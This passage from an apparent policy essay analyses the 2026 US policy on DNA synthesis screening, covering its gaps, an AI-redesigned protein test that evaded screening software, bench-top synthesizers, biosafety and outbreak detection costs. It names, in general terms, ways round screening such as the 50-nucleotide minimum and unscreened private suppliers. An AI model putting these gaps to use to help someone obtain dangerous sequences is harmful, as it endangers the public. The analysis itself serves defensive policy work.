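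The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The table draws on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the earlier framework. A nucleotide is one letter of DNA or RNA.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
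|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same, including those who receive the money indirectly |
| What suppliers check | Each 200-nucleotide stretch of an order, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | Only software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
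| Evidence of compliance | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST tests both the software and the suppliers |
| Bench-top machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that verified software has not authorised |

The new policy takes effect in phases and applies in full from October 2027. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately, for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against a whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

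Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise in *Science*'s report, summarised in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but thought that some of its wording was vague and that the 50-nucleotide minimum still left a way around screening. He also pointed out that the policy binds only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it.

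The lack of coverage for privately funded customers is probably the most serious of these gaps. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the gap abroad. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty, and the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

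Funding is another weakness. The policy requires NIST to write standards, maintain the criteria for dangerous sequences and test suppliers, but only if funding is available. Endy doubts that it will be. Without it, most of the verification that distinguishes the new policy from the old one may not happen.

### Lists of known threats

A supplier that compares orders with a database of known threats assumes that the next threat will look like one of them. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers published a test of this assumption in *Science*. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, some protein sequences that the researchers had redesigned with AI could get past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper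 appeared.

Supporters of screening can fairly treat this as a success, since friendly researchers found the gap and companies closed it quickly. But the researchers had to look for it, and under a law that required only one test, the software would have stayed approved despite the gap. Screening therefore needs a permanent budget for repeated testing, and the size of that budget depends on how often AI produces new ways to evade the software.

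One remedy is to screen sequences for what they do instead of what they resemble. The 2024 framework was due to make this change on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance. The new policy replaced the framework about three weeks after the change was due.

A function-based rule is better suited to unfamiliar threats because legislators do not have to list them. This makes the rule technology-neutral in the sense described earlier, but also harder to apply, because suppliers have to predict what a sequence does rather than look up what it resembles. They will often be unsure, given the shortage of data on viruses that the National Academies described. Biological AI tools may be the best way to make these predictions, in which case progress in AI would help attackers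 design threats and help suppliers detect them. Screening would then become stronger or weaker depending on whether detection or design improves faster.

Uncertain predictions also produce false alarms. Suppose one order in a million is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one. A supplier could reduce that number by making the software less sensitive, but the software would then miss more of the unfamiliar sequences that function-based screening is supposed to catch.

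Bench-top synthesizers make outdated lists a bigger problem, because they print DNA inside the customer's laboratory. If a machine needs approval from verified software, NIST can update the criteria centrally and they will apply to the next job. A machine working offline can only apply the criteria it already has, which is presumably why the policy allows limited offline use on conditions that NIST has verified. The rule covers new machines, but Gronvall worries about the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to replace these or buy them back, but do not have to. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing bench-top synthesizers.

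The 50-nucleotide minimum resembles a compute threshold in that it is easy to check and rests on a forecast, in this case of how hard it will be to build something dangerous from shorter pieces. Monrad and colleagues report that new assembly techniques have already made screening at the length of whole genes insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further fixes. They are optimistic about the fixes, but accept that screening could become "less robust than we previously hoped", in which case they would give it lower priority.

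They noticed these advances within six months. The White House policy calls for a review at least every four years, although NIST can change its standards sooner. NTI would have the Commerce Department review binding rules every two years. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* describes a workshop where experts wanted researchers, policymakers and civil society to keep updating safeguards as risks change. Frequent updates reduce the need to predict AI years ahead, but officials still have to notice each new weakness before an attacker exploits it.

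### Laboratories and materials

Biosecurity aims to prevent deliberate misuse, and biosafety aims to prevent accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that work on AI risks has concentrated too much on misuse. AI is likely to let more people carry out more ambitious experiments, most of them beneficial. If the number of experiments triples and the chance of an accident in each one stays the same, the expected number of accidents also triples.

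Automation gives some idea of how fast that number could grow. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds of experiments, according to Hindustan Times. The cost of the ingredients for a gram of a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

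GovAI is particularly concerned about what it calls "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials without proper training or equipment. Its recommendations include a registry of accidents and near misses, and standards for automated laboratories that specify when to stop an experiment for review. It would also require biosafety certification for access to the riskiest AI models, although this measure does target the AI tools.

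Many of these measures also work against misuse. A laboratory that tracks its dangerous materials and trains everyone who handles them will have fewer accidents and notice thefts more easily. Weapons programmes have accidents too. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, and investigators later linked the outbreak to an accidental release.

The United States already licenses and inspects laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins. IAPS's *Catching bugs* finds that the programme has suspended or revoked at least ten licences since the early 2000s, and infers that laboratories would take more risks without it. The evidence is modest, since nobody knows how many accidents the programme prevented. The programme also relies on a list of pathogens and toxins, so officials would have to add a newly designed pathogen before the rules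 covered it.

Other controls have the same gap as the rules on DNA orders. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* finds that American oversight of research applies mainly to federally funded work, so the government knows little about the rest. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. Governments could fix both problems without forecasting AI capabilities, because the risks from natural pathogens and carelessness already justify doing so.

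The main drawbacks of biosafety measures are that they take staff time and slow experiments. Esvelt expects the new DNA rules alone to add a great deal of work for the officers who oversee safety at research institutions. If the same people have to check purchases, investigate near misses and certify users of AI models, supervision of all three may get worse unless the government adds staff.

### Detection, stockpiles and vaccines

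Sherwood-Randall and colleagues combine prevention with a strategy they call "deterrence by resilience". They want the United States to get better at detecting an outbreak, working out who caused it, treating the victims and recovering. An attacker who expects an attack to fail has less reason to try one. This should work better on a state than on a terrorist who would be satisfied with a partly successful attack.

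Identifying who carried out a biological attack depends more on how AI develops than the rest of the strategy does. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in a summary that Homeland Security News Wire reprints, warns that AI could design agents that evade existing attribution methods. Doctors can treat patients without knowing where a disease came from, but a government cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify.

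Detection needs fewer assumptions because officials can monitor for diseases by sequencing the genetic material in samples, without first deciding which pathogen to expect. IFP, an American think tank, proposes installing early-warning systems at military sites for about $5 million a site, including equipment, running costs and two to four full-time staff. It expects the systems to provide weeks to months of extra warning.

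A rough calculation suggests such a system could be worth buying whatever happens in AI. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion a year, so a system that reduced it by 1% would save $2 billion a year. That would pay for 400 sites at IFP's price of $5 million each, even if that were an annual cost. If AI added a one-percentage-point annual chance of an equally damaging attack, the same 1% reduction would pay for 600 sites. Legislators who disagree about whether AI poses a biological danger could therefore all vote for the first 400.

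Small attacks are also expensive. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five. About 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, as much as 40 of IFP's sites would cost.

*Strengthening the US Medical Countermeasure Enterprise for Biological Threats* (Ravi and Adalja, 2017) points out that drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests also work against both natural outbreaks and attacks. But choosing a vaccine to stockpile requires guessing which disease it will be needed for. The United States has enough smallpox vaccine for every American, according to a workshop report from Sandia National Laboratories. That vaccine protects very well against smallpox but would do little against an unrelated virus. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, from rebuilding.tech, judges that the American system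 did well against the known threats of the 2000s and 2010s, and recommends faster detection and manufacturing for the threats of the next 20 years.

Governments can reduce their dependence on a list by paying for the ability to make new vaccines quickly. Factories and trained staff cost money even when idle, but they are useful in any outbreak. The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab could serve a similar purpose. Any better vaccines or earlier detection it produces would benefit patients even if nobody attempts an attack. For the same reason, Gronvall, who considers DNA screening necessary, would put more resources into vaccines and preparing hospitals.

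### Whether defences can keep up

These defences may still be too slow. An outbreak keeps growing while officials identify the pathogen and companies make and distribute a vaccine. The lead-time formula for capability triggers applies here too. If infections double every D days and the response takes L days, infections grow by a factor of 2^(L/D). The table leaves out the slowdown as people recover or change their behaviour.

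| Infections double every | Growth if the response takes 12 weeks | Growth if it takes 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | about 4,100-fold | 64-fold |
| 3.5 days | about 17 million-fold | about 4,100-fold |

A virus that spreads twice as fast requires a response in half the time. Six weeks of extra warning would offset this in this example, but an attacker might also cause several outbreaks at once and exhaust staff and supplies. Preparation that would have handled every natural outbreak of the past century could then fail.

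AI can also help defenders. In a workshop report, CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expects it to help with detection, attribution and the rapid development of treatments. But defenders must also test a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to hundreds of millions of people, and better software speeds up those steps less than it speeds up design. The laboratory trial of novices suggests that attackers face slow physical work too, but only they choose when to begin.

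The objection therefore depends on a forecast that AI will increase the speed, severity or number of attacks by more than governments can improve their response. A person could expect very capable AI but reject this forecast because they think AI will help defenders more than attackers, or expect only modest progress but accept the forecast because governments may neglect their defences.

The forecast also affects how freely to release the tools. In the earlier loss table, when defences halved the harm from misuse, open release was the best choice only if the chance of danger was below about 5%. If defences cut the harm by 90%, that limit would rise to about 26%, so at a 20% chance of danger open release would replace managed access as the best choice. Two legislators with identical views about AI could therefore disagree about release because one trusts vaccine factories and hospitals more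 than the other.

They could at least gather evidence on that disagreement. NIST can send test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many the suppliers catch, and health agencies can measure how long detection and treatment take in each natural outbreak. Neither would show how well the defences work against a designed pathogen, but a country that needs twelve weeks to respond to an ordinary virus should not count on responding to an unfamiliar one in six.
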